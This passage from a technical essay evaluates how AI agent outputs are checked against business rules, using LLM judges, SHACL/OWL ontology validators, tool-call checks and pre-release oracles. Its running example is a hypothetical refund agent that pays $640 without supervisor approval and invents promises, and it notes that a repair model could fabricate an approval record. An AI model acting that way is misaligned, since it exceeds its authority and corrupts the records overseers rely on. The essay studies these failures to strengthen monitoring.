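Advani also trained a simple classifier on the words in the runs. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks, and Advani reports that it found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flagged the same share of runs. But the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample and 45% of the judge's. A judge that flags a tenth of such a sample can find at most 22% of its false successes. The AUROC figures, which are a fairer comparison,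 still favour the classifier, although its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse.

### Why the results differ

The gap between the first test and the last is not caused by the different measures. For a judge that only answers yes or no, with catch rate *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, AUROC equals

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1+r-f}{2}$$

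GLM-4.7's results on single constraints therefore correspond to an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.64 for the best judge of false success. The tests differ in several other ways.

| | Single constraint | Full guidelines | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does the answer satisfy this constraint? | Which guideline applies to each turn, and does the turn break it? | Did the agent complete the task? |
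| **Evidence** | One answer | A conversation of about 17 turns | A conversation with tool calls and results |
| **Faults** | Deliberate; researchers dropped constraints that judges disputed | Planted; researchers looked for ones that a judge missed | Natural |
| **Best-known result** | 98.8% of violations detected | GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of violating turns | AUROC of 0.64 |

To answer the broad question about completion, the judge must work out which requirements matter, find the relevant tool results and combine its findings into one verdict. It does none of that work when checking the single constraint. The studies also used different judges. Advani's included older models such as GPT-4o, which did much worse than GPT-5 on the full guidelines. Sanayei and colleagues gave the newer GPT-5.6 Sol the full trace and a criterion aimed at one behaviour, and it separated faulty runs from clean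 ones fairly well.

No study changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. It is still safest to make the task resemble the first column. For the refund agent, "Does an approved supervisor request come before the refund?" is a better question than "Did the agent handle the refund correctly?", and the judge should receive the payment and approval records in full.

### Agreement and kappa

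Most evidence on judges comes from general reliability studies, which do not test particular rules. They measure whether a judge agrees with human labels, whether it agrees with itself, and whether irrelevant features sway it. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured all of these for 21 judges on three benchmarks, across about 541,000 judgments.

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the judge agrees with the human label. When violations are rare, this share is a very poor measure of reliability. If humans correctly label 50 of 1,000 outputs as violations and the judge passes all 1,000, the judge agrees with them 95% of the time without catching a single violation.

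Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. If *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e the agreement expected from how often each side uses each label, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The judge passes 100% of the outputs and 95% are clean, so the expected agreement is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The table compares this judge with an invented one that catches 40 of the 50 violations and wrongly flags 38 of the clean outputs.

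| | Passes everything | Catches 40, wrongly flags 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Expected agreement | 95.0% | 88.0% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.60 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 4% |

The two judges have almost the same agreement rate, although only one is useful. Kappa separates them, but it combines misses and false alarms into one number and changes with the share of faulty outputs. If half the outputs contained violations, the second judge would have a kappa of 0.76, even with the same catch and false-alarm rates. A builder therefore needs those two rates as well.

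On MT-Bench, which collects experts' preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of the 21 judges. It agreed with the experts in 84.9% of cases, but its kappa was only 0.511. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap. Norman and colleagues, who attribute the gap to chance, put chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa of 0.77. Ties probably explain much of the rest. The agreement figure excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, and judges may handle those pairs badly.

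Some judges had a much higher kappa on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875, compared with 0.489 on MT-Bench. This is encouraging for rule checking because it shows that judges can be more reliable on questions with a definite answer. But kappa also varied much more between judges on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.283. A team that chose a rule checker based on agreement with human preferences could easily pick one of the worst.

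### Repeatability

A judge that gives the same verdict every time can be consistently wrong. When Norman and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench comparisons, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of all the judges (0.992, where 1 is perfect) but also the strongest position bias. Over pairs it saw in both orders, its choices between the first and second position were 19 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points.

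Position bias does not arise when a judge reads a single output, but the judge can still be consistently wrong, for example by passing every polite reply. *LLM Judges as Raters* found the same gap between repeatability and accuracy in essay scoring, where the judges had no pairs to compare. Each judge's scores were reproducible with only one or two scorings, but the best judge matched the accuracy of a second trained rater on only one of four sets of English essays.

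Two judges can also correlate equally well with human scores but give very different scores. In the same study, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53 with the human scores on Portuguese essays, but Sonnet's scores averaged 149 points lower on a 1,000-point scale. Upgrading from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. Rescoring 20 fixed essays after each upgrade would have detected four of the study's five version changes at least 86% of the time, and a builder could do the same with 20 stored replies.

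### Whether the verdict follows the content

Construct validity is the extent to which an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this into a test with two conditions. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, and it should change its verdict when an edit changes the correct answer:

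$$S=P(\text{same verdict}\mid\text{irrelevant edit}),\qquad R=P(\text{different verdict}\mid\text{relevant edit})$$

Neither *S* nor *R* is informative alone, because a judge that passes everything has a perfect *S* of 1 but an *R* of 0. Paired discrimination similarly compares a clean run with its faulty copy.

The researchers applied the test to seven judges deciding whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators determined which edits made a claim overreach. With thresholds that kept *S* at 0.90 or higher, the judges had an *S* of 0.945, so a study that tested only for bias would have found them reliable. But their *R* was only 0.319, meaning they kept their verdict in about two thirds of the cases where it should have changed.

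The judges were better at noticing that a claim covered more cases than at noticing that it had become more certain, by 0.121 on the same scale. Added certainty matters in customer service, where changing "You may be eligible for a refund" to "You will receive a refund" makes a promise that the shop's rules might forbid. Judges may not be equally weak on business rules, because comparing a refund with a limit requires less interpretation than judging overreach in science, but this is untested.

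Chen and colleagues also examined the benchmarks used to validate judges. On MT-Bench, a simple predictor that used only surface features of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes. A judge could therefore reach much of its agreement with those votes without assessing the content.

### Good impressions and separate criteria

*LLM Judges as Raters* measured the halo effect of a good impression as the remaining correlation between a judge's scores on separate criteria after a statistical model accounted for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity.

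The judges averaged 0.26 on Portuguese essays, compared with 0.15 for trained human raters on English ones. Because the essays and criteria differed, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, who ran the study, had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters. In that comparison, the judges had the lower figure.

| Essay set | Judges' range | Judges' median | The two human raters |
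|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli leaves the question open. The second comparison was not part of the registered plan, and the values depend strongly on the statistical model. The same human raters had values between 0 and 0.26 when the model included only people, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges.

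The evidence for scoring each criterion in a separate call is stronger than the evidence for the comparison with people. Separate calls reduced halo in five of six lower-priced judges, and the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. None of the essay criteria was a rule with a definite answer, so the size of the halo effect on a compliance score is unknown. A builder can measure it by taking replies with a known violation, making them more polite without changing the facts, and counting how often the compliance verdict improves.

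### The numbering of the scale

A judge's score can also depend on whether high or low numbers mean good. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers in a rubric but kept its descriptions, so "excellent" changed from 5 to 1. They then converted the new scores back to the original scale. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same assessment both times.

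Because judges also vary when nothing changes, the researchers ran the original rubric twice and subtracted one agreement rate from the other:

$$\Delta=A_{\text{repeat}}-A_{\text{reversed}}$$

On a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its score 97.7% of the time but matched its reversed score only 80.8% of the time, a difference of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4 had almost the same agreement after reversal, 81.9%, but repeated its score only 86.2% of the time, a difference of 4.3 points. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the difference exceeded two points in 30 of 35 combinations.

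This is a practical risk for a rubric that includes both quality and compliance, because on a scale of 1 to 5, a 5 may be the best score for clarity but the worst for the severity of a violation. Kim and colleagues propose scoring in both directions and averaging the results, which requires a second pass. Averaging suits a quality score, but for a compliance gate it is better to review large disagreements between the two directions, because an average of 3 could hide one verdict of full compliance and another of a serious breach.

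### Agreement with subject experts

Tuan and Sanyal cite an agreement rate of 64% to 68% between judges and experts. The figure comes from *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024). Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4o and the other from GPT-3.5-turbo.

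| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 in the role of an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts among themselves | 75% | 72% |

The last row shows that experts disagreed with one another in more than a quarter of cases. The judge's agreement rate was only seven or eight points below theirs when its prompt told it to act as an expert. However, two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 68% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only 0.36 if the judge and the experts had each picked both answers equally often.

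The experts' written reasons are more relevant to compliance than the percentages. The experts objected to harmful or inaccurate advice, such as an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often failed to mention such problems and favoured detail and close adherence to the prompt. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts should stay involved in evaluation, although newer judges might recognise more of these faults.

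The agreement percentages don't carry over to rule checking, in FAOS or elsewhere. The experts and the judge answered the question "Which response was better overall?", whereas the FAOS scorer graded individual replies against reference answers. A preference also doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. Suppose the refund agent pays out $640 without approval, then writes two drafts, one clear and one muddled. An expert and a judge would both prefer the clear draft, even though both drafts report the same violation. Measuring a judge's accuracy on rules requires testing it on outputs with a known correct verdict for each rule and calculating its catch rate and false-alarm rate.

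## Building a check against the ontology

Language models checked rules most accurately when they had one explicit rule and a short text. A compliance check can create similar conditions by splitting the ontology into single rules and collecting the facts needed to check each one. Once those facts are in a fixed format, ordinary code or a logical reasoner can apply many of the rules, and only the rest need a language model.

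### From an output to a verdict

The check has five steps. The table shows them for the approval rule and the $640 refund.

| Step | Result for the $640 refund | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Select the rules | The agent called the refund tool, so the approval rule applies | Code that links tools to rules |
| Extract the facts | The agent paid $640 for two chairs, and the approval log has no entry for the payment | Code for tool calls and logs; a language model for free text |
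| Map the facts to the ontology | The payment is a refund, and the chairs are items | A lookup table for fixed names; a language model for other wording |
| Test the rule | 640 is more than 500, and there is no approval | Code, a validator or a reasoner |
| Return a verdict with a reason | Flag, with the rule, the amount and the payment event | Code |

The verdict for each rule should be one of four:

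- **Pass:** the rule applies and the facts satisfy it.
- **Flag:** the rule applies and the facts break it.
- **Unknown:** the rule applies, but the check lacks a fact that it needs.
- **Not applicable:** the run contains nothing that the rule covers.

Many tools return only a pass or a failure, so the builder has to add one verdict for when a rule doesn't apply and another for when the check lacks the data to decide. Without them, a conversation about opening hours would pass the refund approval rule, and a refund might pass even though the check failed to load its approval record.

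Code and reasoners give the same result each time for the same facts, but they cannot detect that a fact is wrong. If a language model reads the reply and records the payment as two refunds of $320, the approval rule will pass both, even when it is applied correctly. The chance of an error also grows with the number of facts a rule needs. Suppose a model extracts each fact correctly 95% of the time, and a rule depends on four facts: the amount, the approval, the time of the approval and the refund it applies to. If the errors are independent, all four facts will be right in only about 81% of runs. Code should therefore copy facts from tool calls and logs wherever it can, and a model should extract only facts that appear nowhere else, such as a promise in the reply.

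When a model does extract facts, it can record their source. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (Beer, Klochko and d'Aquin, 2026) describes a system that reads papers about machine-learning models for materials science and stores their details in a database. The language model has to support each extracted value with a quotation or a reference to the passage. For instance, it cites a table in a paper's appendix to show that one model has seven layers. A reviewer of the refund agent could use such references to check a sample of extracted promises quickly.

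### The definition proposed for FAOS

The OntologyValidator that Tuan and Sanyal propose for FAOS would cover the middle of this procedure. It would test a response against their four conditions for compliance, on terms, metric values, workflow references and regulatory claims. Each condition is essentially a lookup in the ontology, once something has found the terms, values and claims in the text. For industries with formal regulatory requirements, Tuan and Sanyal add a logical criterion for a response *a* and an ontology *O*:

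$$\text{valid}(a,\mathcal{O}) \iff \mathcal{O}\not\models\neg a$$

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", and ¬*a* is the negation of the response, so a response is valid unless the ontology entails that it is false. To check this, a program must translate the relevant part of the ontology and the response into logical statements. A reasoner (the paper suggests HermiT or ELK) then looks for a contradiction between them.

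The paper presents the criterion as a way to verify compliance, but the criterion does not give the same results as the four conditions. Three replies from the invented shop show the difference.

| Reply | Four conditions | Logical criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "I have added a loyalty uplift to your refund." | Fails | Valid |
| "I have refunded your final-sale coat." | Passes | Invalid |
| The reply about the $640 refund | Passes | Valid |

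The shop's ontology does not define "loyalty uplift", so the sentence fails the condition on terms. But it passes the logical criterion, because nothing in the ontology rules out a loyalty uplift. The sentence about the coat meets all four conditions, because the ontology defines "refund", "final sale" and "item", and the sentence contains no metric, workflow or regulation. But it fails the logical criterion, because it contradicts the rule against refunding final-sale items. A validator would need both tests, although neither detects the missing approval. It should report their results separately, because an undefined term may only mean that the ontology is incomplete.

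The logical criterion also depends on the ontology being consistent. In standard logic a contradiction entails every statement, including the negation of every possible reply, so two conflicting rules could make the validator reject every reply. Running the reasoner on the ontology alone would reveal the conflict before the validator checks any output.

### OWL and SHACL

OWL is a language for stating what is true in a domain. An OWL ontology contains classes, properties that link their members, and axioms, such as "every refund above $500 has a supervisor's approval". A reasoner derives the consequences. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, lists three things this makes possible in a factory: checking whether one class of station is a subclass of another, whether a configuration contradicts itself, and whether an operator without a certificate may work at a station that requires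 one.

SHACL is a language for stating what data must look like. It works on graphs, which are sets of triples, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as "refund 1, amount, 640". A SHACL shape has a target, which selects the nodes in the graph to test, and constraints that each selected node must satisfy. The validator reports the node that failed, the property, the invalid value and the constraint.

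An example in W3C's 2017 SHACL specification shows how SHACL differs from OWL. Calvin, a person in the data, works for an organisation that the data never describes as a company. The example's shape requires employers to be companies, so the validator reports a violation. If an OWL ontology contained a similar axiom, that whatever a person works for is a company, a reasoner would infer from the same data that Calvin's employer is a company and report no problem. *Shapes Constraint Language*, a set of lecture slides by Bonino (2022), accordingly lists the closed-world assumption among SHACL's features.

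A shape tests only the nodes that its target selects, so it can miss violations. Suppose the shop introduces express refunds and declares them a subclass of refunds in a separate ontology file. Under W3C's definition, the validator looks for subclass statements in the data it is testing. If the statement is missing there, the validator does not treat an express refund as a refund, tests nothing, and reports that the data conforms. It gives the same report when the run contains no refunds. Code around the validator should therefore count the selected nodes and compare that number with the number of refund calls in the log.

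W3C is also preparing SHACL 1.2, but its core specification was still a working draft on August 28, 2026. The 2017 version is the latest W3C Recommendation, so it is the safer basis for a check that has to last.

### The missing approval under both readings

In SHACL, the approval rule could look like this:

```turtle
ex:RefundShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Refund ;
  sh:message "A refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval." ;
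  sh:property [ sh:path ex:amount ; sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ] ;
  sh:or (
    [ sh:path ex:amount ; sh:maxInclusive 500 ]
    [ sh:path ex:approval ; sh:minCount 1 ;
      sh:class ex:SupervisorApproval ]
  ) .
```

Every refund must have exactly one amount, and either that amount is at most 500 or the refund has at least one supervisor's approval. The $640 refund meets neither condition, so the validator reports a violation with the message in the third line. If the check didn't require an amount, a refund with no recorded amount would pass, because the upper limit applies only to amounts that exist.

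The same rule as an OWL axiom, in the usual logical notation, is

$$\text{Refund}\sqcap\exists\,\text{amount}.(>500)\ \sqsubseteq\ \exists\,\text{approval}.\text{SupervisorApproval}$$

It means that every refund above $500 has a supervisor's approval. Given the $640 refund and no recorded approval, a reasoner finds no contradiction, since an approval may exist outside the data. It also infers that this refund has an approval, although it cannot identify one. The output is valid under the FAOS criterion.

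A builder can force a contradiction by having code search the whole approval log for this refund's approval and, if it finds none, add the statement that the refund has no approval. But the code would then have made the closed-world inference itself, and the reasoner would only confirm the result.

Some of the shop's other rules need no closed-world reading, because the evidence of a violation is a fact that is present.

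| Rule | Facts in the data | OWL reasoner | SHACL validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $500 need approval | $640 refund, no approval | No contradiction | Violation |
| No refunds for final-sale items | Refunded coat, marked as final sale | Contradiction | Violation |
| No refunds for final-sale items | Refunded coat, no sale status | No contradiction | No violation |
| Store credit is not a refund | One payment recorded as both | Contradiction | Violation |

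A closed-world check catches a missing fact only if the rule requires that fact. If a shape only forbids refunds for items marked as final sale, the coat without a sale status passes the check. It is safer to require a record that the item was on regular sale, so that missing data causes a violation.

The refund shape also doesn't check that the approval came before the payment, as the rule requires, so an approval given an hour after the payment would pass. The builder can record both times on the refund and add SHACL's `sh:lessThan` constraint to require the approval time to be earlier than the payment time. The extraction code also has to link each approval to the right refund, or an approval for another customer's sofa could let the refund for the chairs pass.

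### What happens if the check reads only the reply

Like a reply-only judge, a check that reads only the reply cannot distinguish the approved run from the unapproved one. A closed-world check would flag both, and an open-world check would pass both.

The correct verdict in this case is "unknown". A missing fact is evidence of a violation only if the check has read a source that would contain the fact if it were true. For approvals, that source is the approval log. If supervisors sometimes approve refunds by telephone and nobody records the call, even the full log will lack some approvals, and the shop has to change its procedure before it can check the rule. Each rule should therefore list the records that must be complete, and the check should return "unknown" when it cannot read them.

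### Checking at the tool call

The earliest useful point for a check is after the agent decides to call a tool but before it makes the call. Chethan built such a check for agents that answer questions about factory data. In one test, a user asked about faults at the bonding station. The agent searched for a station called BOND-1, but the station's identifier was S4. The search returned nothing, and the agent reported that the station had no faults, although it had the highest fault rate on the line that week.

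Chethan's ontology is a Python file of about 700 lines that lists the stations, products, failure codes and required certificates. It doesn't use OWL, because the main task is checking whether a value exists, and a dictionary does that faster than a reasoner. Before a tool runs, the system looks up each identifier in the call. If one is missing from the ontology, the system rejects the call and returns the valid identifiers so the agent can try again. All calls in a session must use the same version of the ontology, which would prevent a refund agent from applying two limits in one conversation.

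The experiment tested the model Qwen3-32B on 72 questions across six industries. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%), and only 14 results were correct. When the tools offered a fixed list taken from the ontology, it invented none, and all 72 results were correct. The paper is inconsistent about the other 27 results from the run without the list. Its table counts them as valid queries that returned nothing, but its text attributes 27 empty results to the invented identifiers.

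This result is stronger evidence for giving the agent a list of valid values than for using an ontology. Chethan acknowledges that an ordinary fixed list would probably have prevented most of the errors. The comparison also did not measure how well the system rejects bad calls, because the model had the list from the start.

A lookup that only confirms identifiers are valid can miss a call that uses the wrong one or breaks a rule. The refund agent's call contained a real order and the correct total, so it would have passed. The check at the tool call must also include the approval rule and have access to the approval log. This is worth the effort because only a check at that point can stop the $640 refund before the shop pays it.

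### Checking before release

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) describes a system that checks the text of an answer before the user sees it. The system answers questions about rivers in the United States, using a graph of 118,047 triples. A language model drafts an answer, and a second model extracts its claims as triples. The "licensing oracle" then checks whether the graph contains each claim and whether the claim satisfies a set of SHACL constraints, such as that a river's length is positive. If any claim fails, the system replies "I don't know".

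The system answered 89.1% of the questions correctly, about the same as a comparable system that retrieved text and had no oracle (89.5%). The oracle's benefit was on the remaining questions, which the system declined to answer instead of answering wrongly. Every refusal was appropriate, which the paper calls an abstention precision of 1.0. A test with 595 questions about philosophers gave almost identical results.

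These perfect scores follow largely from how the paper defines them. The system refuses when the graph lacks a claim, and a refusal counts as appropriate when the graph does not support the claim. The evaluation also assumed perfect claim extraction, so it did not test the step most likely to fail. A language model had supplied about 15% of the graph's attributes, and any errors in them would count as correct. Each condition ran only once.

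The oracle rejected every unsupported claim but only 50% of the claims that violated a SHACL constraint, the most relevant figure for a compliance check. That figure is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which rejects any claim missing from the graph. Perhaps the graph itself contained the violating claims, or the figure covers the constraint test alone.

The oracle would release the reply about the $640 refund, because every claim in it matches the payment records. It would be much better at catching the invented promises that Mohammadi's step judge missed. No record supports the statement that a subscription was cancelled, so the oracle would block that sentence, provided the extraction step identified it as a claim.

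### Checking stored results

A check that runs after a reply is released can't stop it, but it can correct the records and show which earlier runs need attention. Beer and colleagues' system works in a similar way, although it tests a database rather than an agent's replies. A SHACL validator examines the extracted data for each materials-science model. If it finds a violation, a language model receives the report and the original documents, and proposes a correction. The loop repeats until the validator finds no more violations.

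In one case, the data for a model called AlchemBERT listed no training dataset, which broke a rule that every training run must have at least one. The repair model added a dataset, and the data then passed. The finished database covers 49 model versions from 31 families. Beer and colleagues stress that data without violations satisfies only the stated constraints and may still be incomplete or wrong.

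The AlchemBERT rule would have accepted any dataset, including a wrong one. The same loop would be dangerous in the refund shop, because a repair model told that an approval is missing could add one to the data, and the validator would then report that the refund complies. A repair step may change a reply or propose a remedy, but it must not be able to write the records used as evidence.

| | At the tool call | Before release | On stored results |
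|---|---|---|---|
| **System** | Chethan | Ackermann and Emanuilov | Beer and colleagues |
| **What it tests** | Identifiers in a tool call | Claims in an answer | Extracted records |
| **Main result** | Invented identifiers fell from 43% to 0% | No wrong answers released, but only 50% of constraint violations rejected | 49 model versions in the finished database |
| **What a check at this point can prevent** | The action and the reply | The reply | Repetition of the error |

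The three systems did different tasks, so their results cannot show which position is best. A pipeline that both acts and writes needs checks in at least the first two positions, with the approval rule checked at the tool call and the rules about promises checked before release.

### From written policy to constraints

Language models can draft the shapes by translating the policy into them. This happens once for each version of the policy, while extraction happens in every run. A person can review the shapes before they affect any customer, but any error the reviewer misses will recur in every run.

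The most complete test is *PolicyKG*, which translated the policies of a university in Thailand into SHACL. Mistral 7B, a small model, first labeled each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or no rule, and then wrote each rule as a logical formula. Code with a fixed template converted the formulas to SHACL, turning obligations into "at least one value" and prohibitions into "at most zero values".

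| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct type of rule | 385 of 443 rules (86.9%) |
| Well-formed logical formula | 351 of 443 (79.2%) |
| Valid SHACL, including rules translated without a formula | 401 of 443 (90.5%) |
| Correct behaviour on test cases | Precision 0.977 and recall 0.778, on 69 shapes |

The model most often confused permissions with obligations, labeling 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. If it did this to the rule that students may live off campus, the resulting constraint would flag every student who lives on campus. On a set of lease contracts, the model recognized almost no permissions (an F1 score of 0.038, where 1 is perfect), because leases often express them with phrases such as "shall be entitled to". Builders therefore need to retest the translation when they move to a new kind of document.

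Models also invent names for properties. A constraint on a name that the data never uses gives misleading results, because an obligation would flag everyone and a prohibition would flag no one. In a test on 15 rules from the European Union's data protection regulation, only one property name matched the ontology at first. When the model had to choose from a list of permitted names, 11 matched. When it was offered only the ten most similar names from a search of the ontology, 9 matched. The sample is too small to show which method is better.

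The fixed template gave all 351 formulas the correct structure, but it could not restore meaning that a formula had lost. One policy requires students to pay tuition fees before each semester, but its shape requires only that a student have at least one fee payment. A student who paid once, years ago, would pass the check.

Newer and larger models write SHACL fluently but make the same sort of mistakes. *NL2SHACL-Bench* (Zhou, Bobet and Acosta, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5 on 234 constraint descriptions. Gemini's output was always valid SHACL, and the other models produced only a few invalid shapes. The models had more trouble with meaning, especially with conditions, negations and constraints that follow a chain of properties. A typical error was to turn the parts of a conditional rule into separate requirements. In the refund shape, that error would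 forbid every refund above $500 and require approval for every refund below that, including the one for the $120 lamp.

The benchmark probably makes the task easier than it is in a company. The models received the exact names from the ontology and a worked example. Most of the descriptions came from a language model that had seen the finished constraint, so they left little out, while real policies leave out more. In *Automated Validation of Textual Constraints Against AutomationML via LLMs and SHACL*, Westermann, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025) had GPT-4.1 translate three rules about connections in factory networks into SHACL shapes. Experts had to make small corrections to all three. The researchers attribute much of this to the rules themselves, which did not mention that a connection counts in both directions.

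Such errors are hard to find by reading a shape, because a wrong shape can look reasonable. Zhou and colleagues compared shapes by running them on generated data, and even this missed some differences, such as an extra requirement not in the description. Test cases should therefore lie close to the edges of the rule. For the approval rule, a suitable set would include the following.

| Test case | Correct verdict | Result from the refund shape alone |
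|---|---|---|
| $500.00, no approval | Pass | Conforms |
| $500.01, no approval | Flag | Violation |
| $640, approval before payment | Pass | Conforms |
| $640, approval after payment | Flag | Conforms |
| $640, approval log unavailable | Unknown | Violation |
| No refund in the run | Not applicable | Conforms |

The shape gives the wrong result for the late approval and the unavailable log, and it gives the same result for a run without a refund as for one that complies. The late approval needs another constraint, and the other two cases need code around the validator.

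## What ontology checks miss and wrongly flag

Code can apply a rule exactly and still give the wrong verdict, because the rule may be wrong or may not cover the error. Orzechowski and colleagues measured how often this happens when agents answer questions over knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as triples. In their main test, checks against an expert-written ontology for a public database flagged 18.9% of the agents' wrong answers and 16.8% of their correct ones, so the flags were hardly more precise than random flags.

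### The knowledge graph experiment

The database was UniProt, which describes proteins. Seven models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five open-weight models) each answered 210 questions three times, giving 4,410 answers. For each answer, an agent wrote a query in SPARQL, a query language for knowledge graphs, ran it and reported the results. The checks could test the queries behind 3,383 of the answers. Every question had a known correct answer, so the researchers could tell which flagged answers were actually wrong.

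They turned ontologies from three sources into checks with the same software:

- UniProt's publishers wrote the curated ontology, and the researchers used it unchanged.
- The data-derived ontology lists patterns that occur at least five times in the data, such as which classes have which properties.
- Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the remaining ontologies from a summary of the data. It wrote three from the original summary and three from a masked version with opaque identifiers, which made it harder to rely on any memory of UniProt.

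For comparison, a language-model judge, using the same model as the agent, read the question, the query, the results and the answer. A simpler check flagged every query that returned no results.

Suppose 250 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The curated ontology then catches about 47 of them and raises 126 false alarms:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.189\times 250}{0.189\times 250+0.168\times 750}\approx\frac{47}{47+126}\approx 27\%$$

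Random flags would have a precision of 25%. The table applies the same calculation to the other checks.

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Catches in 1,000 | False alarms in 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 47 | 126 | 27% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 21 | 26 | 44% |
| Claude's ontologies, masked names | 5.0% | 1.8% | 13 | 14 | 48% |
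| Claude's third ontology, original names | 43.4% | 24.3% | 109 | 182 | 37% |
| Language-model judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 101 | 122 | 45% |
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 6 | 1 | 89% |

In the experiment, only about 15.5% of all answers were wrong, and 17.1% of the answers that the curated ontology flagged were wrong. The 95% interval for the curated ontology's advantage over random flags runs from −2.3 to +6.3 points, so it may have had no advantage. The data-derived and masked ontologies were more precise, but each missed more than 90% of the wrong answers. The judge caught about twice as many wrong answers as the curated ontology did, at almost the same false-alarm rate.

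Asking a model for an ontology gave unpredictable results. Claude's other two ontologies with original names caught only 6.7% and 8.6% of the wrong answers, although it had written all three from the same material. In a separate test, ontologies by two open-weight models flagged about 60% of the correct queries, compared with about 10% for Claude's. A team that generates its ontology this way therefore has to test the version it plans to use.

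Adding the data-derived check to the curated one caught 3 more wrong answers but raised 28 more false alarms. The share of wrong answers the curated check caught was 14.3 percentage points lower when the agent had the curated ontology in its prompt than when it had the data-derived one. An agent with the ontology in its prompt may avoid the errors the check could catch but still make others. This comparison was exploratory, but it matters for a platform such as FAOS, which puts its ontology in the prompt and would use the same definitions to validate outputs.

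### Planted faults and real errors

The checks looked much better on artificial faults. The researchers altered correct queries by inventing an identifier, swapping one term for another or changing the meaning, such as by replacing a minimum with a maximum. Of the 9,753 faults that changed the answer, the checks caught 60.1% with the curated ontology, 75.6% with the data-derived ontology and about 56% with the masked ontologies.

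Running the query would also have exposed most of these faults. Flagging empty results caught 79.2% of the planted faults with no false alarms, but only 2.5% of the real errors, because the agents' wrong queries nearly always returned something plausible. A builder who tests a check on planted faults should therefore count how many of the faults it catches are in queries that return results.

The curated ontology wrongly flagged 15.0% of 3,630 correct queries, compared with 9.7% for the data-derived ontology and 1.2% to 1.3% for the masked ones. The comparison favours the data-derived ontology, which cannot reject a pattern that occurs at least five times in its source data. It also favours the masked ontologies, which came from a summary of the same data. Even so, the results show that an ontology written by experts is not necessarily a reliable check.

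### Causes of the false alarms

A correct query for Dublin's population fails the check if the ontology does not declare a "population" property, even when the data records the population, because the ontology must declare every term in a query. Two annotators examined 32 of the curated ontology's false alarms and agreed that missing declarations like this caused 17 of them. They attributed another 11 to the closed-world reading, under which a record fails if nobody stated its class. They disagreed about the remaining four.

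The researchers also switched the checks on in stages.

| Checks in use | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Class membership | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| The above, and which classes each property may connect | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| The above, and whether the ontology declares every term | 18.9% | 16.8% |

The rules about which classes a property may connect did no better than flagging at random. The requirement to declare every term added about as many false alarms as those rules did, but more than twice as many correct flags, so it is worth keeping.

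Some ontologies contradict their own data. UniProt's ontology requires one property to have floating-point values, but all 139 are integers. It also limits five properties to one value per record, but some records have two. These mismatches show that the publishers had not tested every rule against the data, but none of the 32 audited false alarms came from these contradictions.

Omissions from the ontology caused more false flags in other databases. The ontology of Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, leaves out four properties that each appear between 15,032 and 90,295 times in its data. The curated check flagged between 23% and 63% of correct answers there, depending on the model. In a private graph of nearly a billion triples, 94.2% of the triples used an identifier that differed from the ontology's own, and the check flagged 56% to 73% of correct answers. After an expert spent three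 hours matching 115 terms to the data, that range rose to 70% to 85%. The newly recognised terms may have made more rules apply, but the study does not establish the reason.

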